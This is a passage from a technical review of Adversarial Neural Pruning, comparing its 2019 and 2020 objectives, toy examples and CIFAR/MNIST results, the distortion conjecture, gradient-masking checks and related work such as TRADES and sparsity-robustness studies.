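4. It takes a separate gradient step on $a$ and $b$, the two numbers that describe the posterior over each unit's keep probability.

After training, Adversarial Neural Pruning removes units with a very small mean keep probability, as in beta-Bernoulli dropout. It uses standard PGD but attacks the masked network instead of the full one, which avoids overestimating the pruned network's robustness. A small overestimate can remain because the attacked images stay fixed while the mask takes its gradient step, so the update can fit that particular attack. PGD then attacks the network with the updated mask on the next batch, which should correct most of this.

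The published settings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use 10 PGD steps of size 0.007 within a limit of 0.03. For MNIST, they use 20 steps of size 0.01 within a limit of 0.3. Those 20 steps can change a pixel by at most 0.2, so unless the training attack starts from a random point, it never reaches the 0.3 limit, which the 40-step test attack can reach.

### The objectives in one notation

Write $x$ for a clean image, $\tilde x$ for the attacked version, and $V$ for the average distortion of the units. In the October 2019 version, the weights minimise

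$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,L(\theta \odot m, x, y) + (1-w)\,L(\theta \odot m, \tilde x, y) + \lambda\,V(x,\tilde x)\,\big],$$

where $w$ is the share of the clean loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the distortion penalty. At $w = 1$ the classification part is ordinary training, and at $w = 0$ it is adversarial training.

Adversarial Neural Pruning writes β where this formula has $w$. The text describes β as the strength of the adversarial loss, but in the paper's formula β multiplies the clean loss. Someone who followed the text and set β to 0.9 to make a network very robust would get mostly clean training. The October version doesn't give the value used, so a reader can't tell how much the clean loss counted.

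The mask has its own objective. Its parameters minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\big[L(\theta \odot m_n,\, \tilde x_n,\, y_n)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

with the KL term that beta-Bernoulli dropout uses. The clean image $x_n$ appears here only as the starting point of the attack. Compared with pruning on clean loss, the only difference is that $\tilde x_n$ has replaced $x_n$.

The ICML version drops $w$ and uses β for the factor on the KL term. This makes the two versions easy to misread side by side:

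| | October 2019 | ICML 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose of the pruning | Prioritise features by their contribution to clean and adversarial loss | Prune high-distortion features to reduce distortion and adversarial loss |
| Objective for the weights | $w$ × clean + $(1-w)$ × adversarial + λ × distortion | Adversarial + λ × distortion |
| Objective for the mask | Adversarial + KL | Adversarial + β × KL |
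| What the authors call β | The clean-loss weight | The factor on the KL term |

The stated purpose changed along with the formulas. In the ICML abstract, Madaan and colleagues no longer claim to rank features by both losses. In October 2019 they attributed the gain in robustness to pruning vulnerable features, but by 2020 they attributed it to suppressing distortion, which the penalty on the weights also does.

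The published code gives values for the later version. One of its settings for β is 4, which is too large for a mixture weight, so β must be the KL factor. If the prior is the one Lee and colleagues used, keeping a unit lowers the objective only when the unit's contribution to the adversarial loss, summed over the training set, exceeds about 11.6β nats.

| | β | λ | Break-even contribution per training image |
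|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.001 | 0.0008 nats |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 nats |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0002 nats |

Because these thresholds are low, the sign of the adversarial contribution will decide the outcome for most units, and β will matter only for units that make almost no difference.

### How the clean loss can reach the mask

Hold the weights and the other masks fixed, and let $p$ be one unit's mean keep probability. The mask objective for that unit is then approximately

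$$-\,p\,N\Delta_k^{\text{adv}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p),$$

where $\Delta_k^{\text{adv}}$ is the unit's contribution to the adversarial loss. The contribution to the clean loss does not appear. Two units with the same adversarial contribution get the same keep probability, even if one of them is essential on clean images and the other is useless there.

In the October version, the clean loss can still affect the mask indirectly. It changes the weights, which changes what each unit contributes under attack, and that in turn changes the mask. This is a poor substitute for ranking by both losses, because it can push the mask in the wrong direction.

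The toy classifier with two inputs shows the problem. Unit A's output stays at $x_1$, and unit B's output is $b\,x_2$, where training now chooses $b$, which was previously fixed at 20. With $w = 0.7$, no distortion penalty and both units switched on, the weight objective is lowest at $b \approx 5$. B then contributes +0.11 to the clean loss and −0.18 to the adversarial loss. The mixture is $0.7 \times 0.11 - 0.3 \times 0.18$, or about +0.02, so keeping B lowers the loss that trains the weights. The mask objective includes only the −0.18, so the mask removes B.

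Raising $w$ doesn't help B. The best $b$ is zero for any $w$ up to about 0.54, and beyond that it grows with $w$. A larger $b$ makes B easier to exploit, so a heavier emphasis on clean accuracy pushes the mask harder toward removing B, the unit that provides it. In a deep network, the clean term could equally strengthen a unit that also helps under attack. Its effect on the ranking has no fixed sign, so it is unreliable.

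A reasonable defence of the design is that a mask with a low adversarial loss must also have a low clean loss. The attacker may always choose to change nothing, so the true adversarial loss on an image is never lower than the clean loss. This limits the clean loss of the pruned network as a whole, but it doesn't make the order of the units depend on their clean contributions. In the toy classifier, removing B lowers the adversarial loss to 0.37. The clean loss stays below that but rises from 0.05 to 0.31.

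The relative learning rates of the mask and weights may also matter. Lee and colleagues trained the weights at a tenth of the learning rate of the mask parameters. The code for Adversarial Neural Pruning builds on an existing library of dropout methods, and if it uses the same ratio, the mask parameters change faster than the weights. The initial weights come from ordinary training, and many useful units are probably still easy to exploit. The mask could switch off some of these units before adversarial training might have repaired them. A unit that is nearly always off receives almost no gradient, so its weights stop improving. With β = 2 and the same prior, a unit whose keep probability has fallen to 0.0001 would need an adversarial contribution of about 0.1 nats per CIFAR-10 image to return, some 200 times the break-even value. The mask may therefore remove some units that longer training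 would have made robust.

### Four units under three rankings

The invented example below shows how much the choice of loss can change a ranking. It lists the contributions of four units in nats per image, and the middle column is the average of the other two.

| Unit | Clean loss ($w = 1$) | Equal mixture ($w = 0.5$) | Adversarial loss ($w = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| B | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
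| C | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| D | 0 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| **Order, best first** | **A, B, C, D** | **A, C, B, D** | **A, C, D, B** |

A is the best unit under every weighting. B falls from second place to last as the weight moves from the clean loss to the adversarial one. Its mixed contribution is

$$0.08\,w - 0.06\,(1-w) = 0.14\,w - 0.06,$$

which is zero at $w \approx 0.43$. Above that value B is worth keeping, and below it removal lowers the mixed loss. B changes places with C at $w \approx 0.61$ and with D at $w \approx 0.38$.

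A mask trained on the mixture would keep B at $w = 0.5$. Over 50,000 images, B's contribution of 0.01 adds up to 500 nats, far more than the KL penalty for keeping it. Adversarial Neural Pruning would remove B with the same contributions, whatever $w$ the weights were using, because its mask objective corresponds to the last column. (In real training a different $w$ would also change the weights, and so the contributions themselves. The example holds them fixed.)

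The learned keep probabilities would not fully reproduce that last column either. A and C would both be close to 1, with A slightly higher. B and D both have negative contributions, so they would fall to about 0.0001 and effectively tie, although removing B lowers the adversarial loss six times as much as removing D does.

Whether B *should* go depends on what the classifier is for. If a fraction $1-w$ of its inputs are attacked, the mixed loss is the average loss in use. When one input in a hundred is attacked, $w$ is 0.99 and B is the second most valuable unit of the four, so an adversarial-only mask gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy for protection that is rarely needed. The argument for such a mask is that an average may be the wrong measure when a single successful attack does serious damage, or when attackers will target whatever weakness they find. Anyone who accepts that argument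 should set $w$ near zero and shouldn't claim to be ranking by both losses.

To rank by both in the plain sense, the mask objective itself has to contain both:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_q\big[w\,L(\theta\odot m_n, x_n, y_n) + (1-w)\,L(\theta\odot m_n,\tilde x_n,y_n)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

This would add at most one forward and backward pass per batch, which is little compared with the ten or twenty that PGD already requires. Neither version of Adversarial Neural Pruning uses this objective.

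### Two slips in the October 2019 version

Anyone implementing the method from the October 2019 text has to correct two more errors. Lee and colleagues' paper, the source of the mask, shows how to correct both.

The October version of Adversarial Neural Pruning states the mask objective as minimising the evidence lower bound. Good masks make this bound large, so Lee and colleagues maximise it. Minimising it would reward masks that make the correct labels improbable. It would also reward a large KL term, which has no upper limit, so the problem would have no solution. The intended objective must be to minimise the bound's negative, which is the mask objective given above.

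The other error is in the appendix, where the pruning rule removes units whose "drop probability" is small. The mask nearly always keeps such units. Lee and colleagues apply their threshold to the keep probability instead. In the four-unit example with 50,000 images and β = 2, A's drop probability would be about 0.0003 and C's about 0.0008. The rule as printed would therefore prune A and C and keep B and D, which is the opposite of what it should do.

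Neither slip tells against the reported results, since code that followed the text literally would hardly have produced a working classifier.

### The distortion penalty

Unlike the loss, the term $\lambda V$ in the weight objective penalises any change in the units' outputs under attack, whether or not it affects the prediction. In the original toy classifier, the attack changes A's output from 1 to 0.8 and B's from 2 to −2. The average distortion is $(0.2 + 4)/2 = 2.1$, nearly all of it from B. Reducing B's multiplier from 20 to 10 lowers the average to 1.1, so the penalty pushes B's multiplier down.

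Madaan and colleagues conjecture that distortion inside the network is the leading cause of adversarial vulnerability. If so, the penalty gives every layer a direct training signal, whereas the adversarial loss gives a signal only at the output. But a unit with high distortion is not always harmful. Later layers may cancel the distortion, or the unit's output may drop sharply and still push the prediction the right way.

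The penalty also depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing a ReLU unit's weights and constant by ten and multiplying the weights applied to its output by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged but cuts the unit's distortion by a factor of ten. If B output $2x_2$ and the final sum multiplied that by 10, the toy classifier would be just as easy to fool, but B's distortion would be 0.4 instead of 4. Training can therefore lower the penalty without making the network harder to fool. Weight decay discourages extreme rescaling but doesn't rule it out.

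It is hard to tell from the published settings how strongly the penalty affects training. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had an average distortion of 0.05. If the training term is the same average, then with λ = 0.0001 it adds only 0.000005 to the objective, which could hardly affect training. On CIFAR-100, with λ = 0.1, it would add about 0.008. If the code sums the distortion over all units instead, the penalty would be thousands of times larger and could matter on both datasets.

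On the code page, Madaan and colleagues describe the mask as pruning vulnerable features by minimising both the adversarial loss and this penalty. In the formulas, however, only the weights are trained to minimise the penalty. Distortion, like the clean loss in October 2019, can therefore affect which units are pruned only by changing the weights. A unit with very high distortion will stay if it lowers the adversarial loss, and a unit with no distortion will be pruned if it does nothing to lower that loss.

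### TRADES, another way to combine the losses

The mixture in the October version is one of several ways to train on clean and attacked images together. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a widely used alternative called TRADES. It keeps the clean loss whole and adds a penalty for disagreement between the clean prediction and the attacked one:

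$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of label probabilities for $x$, $D$ measures how far apart two such lists are, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy for $D$ and write $1/\lambda$ for $\kappa$. Their $\lambda$ is unrelated to the distortion penalty. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a KL divergence for $D$.

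The idea comes from splitting the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two groups. It gets some inputs wrong even without an attack, which is the natural error. Others it gets right, but a permitted change can flip the answer, which is the boundary error. The total under attack is the sum of the two. A mixture with clean weight $w$, if applied to errors instead of losses, would therefore be

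$$w\,R_{\text{nat}} + (1-w)\,(R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}) = R_{\text{nat}} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

So the mixture can never give a boundary error more weight than a natural one. TRADES can, and Zhang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1 or 6 in their main experiments. The correspondence is only approximate when smooth losses replace error counts.

Zhang and colleagues construct a problem in which the correct label alternates along a line in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can flip every answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The mixture of errors above is $1-w$ for the perfect classifier and ½ for the constant one, so the constant classifier has the lower error when $w$ is below ½. TRADES also tends towards the constant classifier as $\kappa$ grows.

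The two methods treat misclassified images differently. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 both before and after the attack. The adversarial loss is 0.92, and its gradient pushes the attacked prediction towards the true label. The KL disagreement is zero, so only the clean loss corrects the prediction in TRADES. Because the disagreement term doesn't involve the label, it also works on unlabelled images. The attack cannot start exactly at the clean image, where the disagreement is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a small amount of random noise.

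The choice of loss makes little difference for the toy classifier. The KL disagreement is 1.22 for the full network and 0.004 without unit B. Removing B lowers the TRADES objective when $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.22, and lowers the mixture loss when the adversarial share $1-w$ exceeds about 0.20.

On real networks the difference was larger. Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES on CIFAR-10 against an earlier regularisation method whose added term compares the attacked prediction with the true label, as the adversarial part of the October mixture does. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.031, the results were:

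| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, attacked prediction against label | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, $\kappa = 1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, $\kappa = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At $\kappa = 1$, TRADES was better on both measures, so it didn't improve one at the expense of the other. On a smaller network, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. If $w$ has an effect anywhere near as large, the October 2019 version's failure to give its value is a serious gap.

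Adversarial logit pairing is the method most similar to the October weight objective. Both mix the clean and adversarial losses and add a penalty for differences between clean and attacked outputs, but adversarial logit pairing compares only the network's final outputs, whereas the distortion penalty compares the outputs of hidden units. The TRADES penalty also uses only the final prediction. Rescaling a hidden unit and compensating in the next layer can therefore lower the distortion penalty but not the TRADES penalty.

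TRADES could also train the mask. Each unit's keep probability would then depend on its contribution to the clean loss plus $\kappa$ times its contribution to the disagreement, so whether a unit like B survived would depend on the engineer's explicit choice of $\kappa$. In their comparisons, Madaan and colleagues use TRADES only to train an unpruned network.

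## Adversarial Neural Pruning: what the experiments show

Madaan, Shin and Hwang tested their method with LeNet-5 on MNIST and with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked the networks in the same way as the networks pruned on clean loss, with 40 steps of PGD or with attacks transferred from another network. The perturbation limit was again 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on both CIFAR datasets. The CIFAR limit equals 7.65 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which makes the attacks slightly easier to resist than those with the usual limit of 8.

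The 2020 results average five runs with different random seeds. The tables in the October 2019 version of *Adversarial Neural Pruning* average three runs, although its appendix mentions five. All the accuracy figures come from the method's inventors and are best read as claims made in 2019 and 2020.

### How much the mask adds

On CIFAR-10, Madaan and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 56.21% for the full method and 49.85% for adversarial training of the unpruned network. The two versions of the paper give these figures, with standard deviations for the earlier one:

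| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | October 2019 | ICML 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.93% ± 0.5 | 49.85% |
| Adversarial training from a pretrained network | 52.25% ± 0.7 | 52.25% |
| Adversarial training with the distortion penalty | 51.52% ± 0.2 | 51.52% |
| Mask alone | 55.31% ± 0.3 | 55.63% |
| Mask and distortion penalty | 56.16% ± 0.3 | 56.21% |

The full method gains 6.4 points over plain adversarial training in the 2020 figures. (The 14.78% gain reported in the October version is relative and corresponds to 7.2 percentage points.) A good part of this gain comes from starting with a trained network, as Adversarial Neural Pruning does. Adversarial training reaches 52.25% when it starts from one too. Against that baseline, the mask alone adds about 3.4 points in the 2020 figures and 3.1 in the 2019 figures, both well outside the spread between runs.

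In the 2020 figures, the distortion penalty adds only 0.6 points once the mask is in place. Used alone, the penalty does slightly worse than pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 explanation that the gain in robustness comes from suppressing distortion. The ablation better supports the October 2019 explanation that most of the gain comes from pruning.

The figures for pretraining and the penalty alone are the same in both versions, but the other three changed. Madaan and colleagues apparently reran some methods and kept older results for others, so differences of half a point between rows don't mean much.

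CIFAR-100 is harder, and the gains are smaller. These are the October 2019 figures:

| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.43% ± 0.3 | 18.34% ± 0.4 |
| Adversarial training from a pretrained network | 57.14% ± 0.9 | 19.86% ± 0.6 |
| Adversarial training with the distortion penalty | 57.14% ± 0.5 | 19.22% ± 0.2 |
| Mask alone | 57.80% ± 0.3 | 21.29% ± 0.4 |
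| Mask and distortion penalty | 57.38% ± 0.4 | 21.92% ± 0.3 |

Here the mask adds 1.4 points over pretraining. That is about 3.4 standard errors, with three runs of each, so the effect is probably real. The 2020 figures are a little higher, at 19.07% for adversarial training and 22.35% for the full method. TRADES, which prunes nothing, reached 21.21% in that comparison, about the same as the mask alone a year earlier. So on this dataset, changing the training loss helped roughly as much as learning which units to remove.

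The MNIST results don't clearly show that the mask helps. Adversarial accuracy was 89.12% with the mask alone and 88.26% with pretraining, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The full method's reported accuracy rose from 89.89% in 2019 to 91.31% in 2020, while that of adversarial training stayed at 88.03%. All of these are below the 93.2% that Mądry and colleagues got from a different network under one 40-step PGD run. If the baseline used the same training settings, part of the reason may be that the MNIST training attack can fall short of the 0.3 limit.

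A mask trained only on the adversarial loss could remove units that matter on clean images, but the CIFAR results show no sign of this. In the 2020 version, the full method's clean accuracy was 88.18% on CIFAR-10 and 59.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.50% and 57.14% for pretrained adversarial training. The weights in that version aren't trained on a clean loss either, so the improvement must have another source. The October version attributes it to the regularising effect of a sparser network. On MNIST, however, the mask alone raised the clean error from 0.82% to 1.33%, and adding the distortion penalty reduced it to 0.95%.

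Madaan and colleagues called their CIFAR results state of the art, which was true among the methods they ran on VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, ADMM, a non-Bayesian pruning method, reached 47.37% at about the same reported sparsity, and TRADES reached 52.08%. But Zhang and colleagues had already reported 56.61% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a different network, 20 PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 0.031. Madaan and colleagues' 2020 result only matches that figure, though with a much smaller set of units.

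### A clean mask against an adversarial mask

The ablation compares pruning with no pruning, so it doesn't show whether the adversarial loss picks better units than the clean loss. The closest test is the frozen-mask experiment described earlier. In that experiment, a clean mask gave slightly more robustness than adversarial training of the full network but did worse than an adversarial mask. Madaan and colleagues ran it at several sparsity levels and published the results only as curves.

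The clean mask may be worse than it looks, because the network with the frozen mask was pretrained before adversarial training began. In the 2020 figures, pretraining alone added 2.4 points on CIFAR-10. If a clean mask improves only slightly on adversarial training from scratch, it may do worse than a full pretrained network would. If so, the clean ranking discards units that adversarial training could have used.

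Adversarial Neural Pruning differs from a frozen mask in more than how it ranks units. Its mask is random and keeps changing while the weights learn to resist attacks. The weights adapt as units gradually disappear, and the random switching acts as dropout, which can reduce overfitting. With a frozen mask, neither effect occurs. Either one could account for some of the advantage, even if both masks ended up keeping equally good units.

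The number of surviving units suggests that the two masks have a lot in common. On CIFAR-100, the October version lists how many filters each layer keeps after pruning on the clean loss and after pruning on the adversarial loss:

| VGG-16 layer | Full network | Clean mask | Adversarial mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th convolutional | 128 | 123 | 122 |
| 7th convolutional | 256 | 84 | 77 |
| 10th convolutional | 512 | 18 | 17 |
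| 12th convolutional | 512 | 157 | 177 |
| Last hidden layer | 512 | 101 | 45 |

The only large difference between the clean and adversarial masks is in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial mask keeps fewer than half as many units. No convolutional layer differs by more than 13%. On MNIST, the large difference is instead in the first layer, where the clean mask keeps 14 of 20 filters and the adversarial mask keeps 7. The later MNIST layers are nearly the same size.

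So pruning with either loss keeps mostly similar numbers of units in each layer, but the units themselves may differ, and these counts can't show whether they do. A convincing test would apply each mask to the same pretrained weights and train both networks adversarially with the masks frozen. Any remaining difference between the networks would come from the choice of units. A third mask, with the same number of units per layer chosen at random, would show whether that choice matters much.

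Madaan and colleagues multiplied the KL term by factors from 1 to 8 to prune VGG-16 networks to different levels of sparsity. Their method outperformed adversarial training up to about 80% sparsity, beyond which both clean and robust accuracy fell. They attribute the fall to lost capacity and the removal of robust features.

That explanation is plausible given how units contribute to the loss. At moderate sparsity, pruning mostly removes units that do little or cause harm, and many different rankings could find those. Past 80% sparsity, the method has to choose among units that all lower the adversarial loss, so the ranking matters more and each mistake raises the loss more. The mask also can't treat two units as substitutes for each other, which is a bigger handicap when few units are left.

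### Does distortion cause vulnerability?

The distortion penalty rests on the conjecture that distortion in the hidden layers is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In support, the October version argues that if any layer completely suppressed the attacker's change, the network would classify the attacked image as it does the clean one. This is true because if both images produce the same output at one layer, they produce the same output at every later layer.

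To measure distortion, Madaan and colleagues take the average absolute change in a unit's output $z_k$ when PGD turns the clean image $x$ into $\tilde x$. They average this over the $N_l$ units in each layer and then over all $L-1$ layers before the output:

$$v_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|z_k(x) - z_k(\tilde x)\big|, \qquad V = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l} v_{lk}.$$

The formal definition mistakenly counts a unit as robust if there *exists* an attacked version with an average change below some threshold. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so every unit is robust by this definition, and many are also vulnerable. The change should have to stay below the threshold for *every* permitted attack. Even with this correction, measuring $v_k$ under PGD gives only a lower bound, because PGD is designed to raise the network's loss, not to disturb any particular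 unit.

The conjecture predicts that networks with low distortion should be hard to attack. The 2020 figures don't bear this out:

| | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 distortion | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.077 | 13.79% | 0.143 | 2.81% |
| Clean-loss pruning | 0.037 | 14.30% | 0.067 | 3.12% |
| Adversarial training | 0.050 | 49.85% | 0.079 | 19.07% |
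| TRADES | 0.045 | 52.08% | 0.065 | 21.21% |
| Adv-BNN | 0.267 | 51.87% | 0.446 | 19.40% |
| Mask and distortion penalty | 0.019 | 56.21% | 0.035 | 22.35% |

Clean-loss pruning has less distortion than adversarial training on both datasets, but almost no robustness. On CIFAR-100 it has nearly the same distortion as TRADES, which is about seven times as robust. Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained network with a posterior over its weights, has by far the most distortion and is about as robust as the other adversarially trained networks.

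One reason for the mismatch is that pruned units count as zero in the average distortion, $V$, so pruning lowers $V$. Deleting a unit that no later layer uses would lower $V$ without changing any prediction. The fall in $V$ therefore does not establish why sparse networks are more robust, although Madaan and colleagues treated it as the obvious reason in October 2019.

The full method's average distortion of 0.019 on CIFAR-10 counts the 76.5% of units it removes as zeros. Averaged over only the surviving units, the distortion is about 0.08, higher than the 0.05 of an adversarially trained network that keeps every unit. This estimate is as rough as the earlier one for clean-loss pruning, but the low overall average does not prove that the surviving units are unusually stable.

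Like the distortion penalty, this measure depends on scale, so rescaling adjacent layers changes it without changing the predictions. The problem remains in VGG-16 even though batch normalisation standardises each unit's input to the ReLU, because batch normalisation normally includes a learned scale for each unit. It would be somewhat better to measure the change relative to the size of the original output. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing the length of the change in a layer's outputs by the length of the clean outputs. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change this ratio, though rescaling single units still can.

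The published distortion values also change between versions. For Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10, distortion is 0.044 in the October version and 0.267 in the 2020 results. On MNIST, it rose from 0.045 to 0.364, while robust accuracy stayed at 88.44%. For pretrained adversarial training on MNIST, distortion rose from 0.043 to 0.412, while robust accuracy stayed at 88.26%. Since the MNIST accuracies are identical across versions, the networks were probably the same and the measurement changed. The published commands include an option for the type of vulnerability, set to "expected", so the code may well have had more than one way to compute it. A measure that can rise eightfold on what seems to be the same network is weak support for a causal claim.

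The best evidence that reducing distortion improves robustness comes from the penalty, because it targets distortion directly. In October 2019, adding the penalty to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 cut distortion from 0.051 to 0.024 and raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points, without removing any units. So reducing distortion, or something that changes along with it, seems to help a little. But the mask alone had nearly the same distortion, 0.022, and its robust accuracy was another 3.8 points higher, a difference that distortion can't account for.

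Madaan and colleagues also published histograms of the distortion of individual units in the first layer. Clean-loss pruning sets some units to zero and leaves the distortion of the rest widely spread. Adversarial training lowers the distortion of all units. Adversarial Neural Pruning sets the most units to zero and also lowers the distortion of the rest. The histograms are more informative than an average because they separate removed units from stable ones. However, they cover only the first layer, where distortion depends directly on the pixels, while the conjecture is about deeper layers.

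A narrower version of the conjecture would fit the data, in which the change in the final layers' outputs must stay small only along the directions that separate classes. Even a small change along those directions can be enough to change the predicted class. Large changes elsewhere do no harm if later layers cancel them. The adversarial loss measures the harmful change directly, which may be why training the mask on that loss works better than training the weights to reduce distortion.

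### How far to trust the attacks

Robust accuracy measured with PGD is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A particular concern is *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the network's gradients useless to attacks that follow them but leaves the network as easy to fool as before. Random masks could have this effect, and so could a penalty that flattens the hidden layers' response to the input.

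One check in the October version raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the full method's robust accuracy fell only from 56.16% to 56.12%, and that of adversarial training from 48.93% to 48.75%. On CIFAR-100, the full method's fell from 21.92% to 21.85%. These small drops are good evidence that the 40-step attack was already about as strong as PGD could be. They are weaker evidence against gradient masking, because an attack with useless gradients makes no progress however many steps it takes.

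Changing the attack limit is more useful here. If gradients were useless, a larger limit wouldn't help the attacker much, but on CIFAR-10 it clearly did:

| Attack limit | Adversarial training | Mask and distortion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.92% | 72.17% |
| 0.03 | 48.93% | 56.16% |
| 0.05 | 34.54% | 40.89% |
| 0.07 | 23.01% | 27.88% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily, and the advantage over adversarial training stays between about 5 and 7 points. In the 2020 results, the full method kept 71.44% accuracy against transferred attacks, far more than under direct PGD. This also suggests that the method's gradients are not misleading, because if they were, an attack computed on another network might well have done better than one that used them.

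Plots of the loss around an image support this too. The surface is jagged for the ordinary network and smoothest for Adversarial Neural Pruning, and smooth surfaces are easy for PGD to climb. But according to the text, the plots' two axes follow the sign of the gradient, while according to the caption, they are two random directions. Random directions would be much less informative, because a surface can look flat in nearly every direction and still rise steeply in the one an attacker picks.

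The published commands for Adversarial Neural Pruning don't show whether PGD attacked a network with averaged masks, which beta-Bernoulli dropout uses after training, or one with freshly drawn masks. If the masks were random, PGD would have computed each gradient on a slightly different network from the one that later classified the image, which would have weakened the attack. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many mask draws at every step.

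The effect is probably modest, because surviving units tend to have keep probabilities well above 0.9. If 1,000 units each had a keep probability of 0.99, about ten would be off in any one draw. But adversarial training of this VGG-16 leaves many images close to the boundary between correct and incorrect classification, and the mask's advantage over the pretrained baseline is only 3.4 points. Even a small weakness in the attack could account for a noticeable part of that advantage.

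All the tests in the October version, and all the attacks in the published commands, are either PGD or transferred attacks. AutoAttack, which only appeared in 2020, would be the obvious test to run on this method because it includes an attack that uses no gradients. Preferably, someone independent would run it with the averaged mask fixed. A fair test would also attack the pretrained baseline in the same way. AutoAttack would very likely lower both figures, but the remaining gap between them is what matters for the ranking.

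### Does sparsity itself help?

The results above would mean less if sparse networks were generally more robust, regardless of which units were pruned. Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2018.

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue that sparsity improves robustness up to a point. They trained ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, repeatedly removed the weights with the smallest magnitude, and retrained after each round. Robustness rose as the networks became sparser, then fell with further pruning. They found the same pattern when they added a penalty to the training loss to make the units' outputs sparse. Under a one-step gradient attack, a fully connected digit classifier got 28.6% of images right with 45% of the units feeding its last layer inactive, 39.9% with 76% inactive, and 21.0% with 95% inactive. Its clean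 accuracy stayed close to 98% throughout, so measuring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes in robustness.

The paper's theoretical argument concerns the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Removing weights at random, while leaving the rest unchanged, lowers an upper bound on this constant on average. An attacker needs a larger change to the input to change the network's answer when the constant is smaller.

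The attacks are the weak point of this evidence. Guo and colleagues tested networks without adversarial training, using one-step attacks and methods that look for the smallest input change that fools the network. When Madaan and colleagues tested clean-loss pruning with 40-step PGD, robust accuracy stayed at zero on MNIST and rose by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. Their perturbation limit on MNIST was 0.3, though, compared with 0.1 for Guo and colleagues. Sparsity seems to make weak attacks less effective but to do very little against strong ones.

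Wang, Ding and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (2018). According to the October version of *Adversarial Neural Pruning*, they found that robustness decreases as sparsity increases. That version criticises both sides for not training their networks adversarially and for using simple pruning rules that don't account for robustness.

The toy classifier from the start shows how both results can occur. Its score is $x_1 + 20x_2$, and an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can lower the score by $0.2 \times (1 + 20) = 4.2$. Unit B accounts for 4 of this and adds only 2 to the clean score, so removing it helps against the attack. Unit A accounts for 0.2 and adds 1, so removing it hurts. In a linear classifier with fixed weights, removing an input helps against the attack when the input's typical size is smaller than the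 attack limit. The size of its weight affects only how much removal helps or hurts. Magnitude pruning would remove A because its weight is smaller, which would make the network more vulnerable. With different data, magnitude pruning might have removed the more vulnerable unit instead.

Two papers from 2025 reach conclusions that look incompatible. Barsbey and colleagues find that structure that makes a network easy to prune also makes it easier to attack. When a few units carry most of a layer's weight, an attacker can target those units and get a large response. Suppose the squared weights of a layer add up to 1. Each unit's weight vector has length 0.1 if the total is spread evenly over 100 units, but length 0.5 if it is split equally among only four, so the best attack on a single unit moves its output five times as far.

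The experiments used training penalties that concentrate a network's weights, and controlled the overall size of the weights so that only the concentration varied. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell as concentration rose in fully connected networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but left the relative harm from concentration unchanged. The test attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so these results are stronger evidence than the 2018 experiments.

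Most of these comparisons use networks that are ready for pruning but not yet pruned. When Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained networks, the concentrated network was never as robust as the ordinary one had been before pruning. But as they removed more filters, the ordinary network deteriorated quickly, while the concentrated one held up considerably better. Concentration could therefore still be the better choice for heavy pruning. Barsbey and colleagues also found that keeping the largest filters closer in size preserved more robustness.

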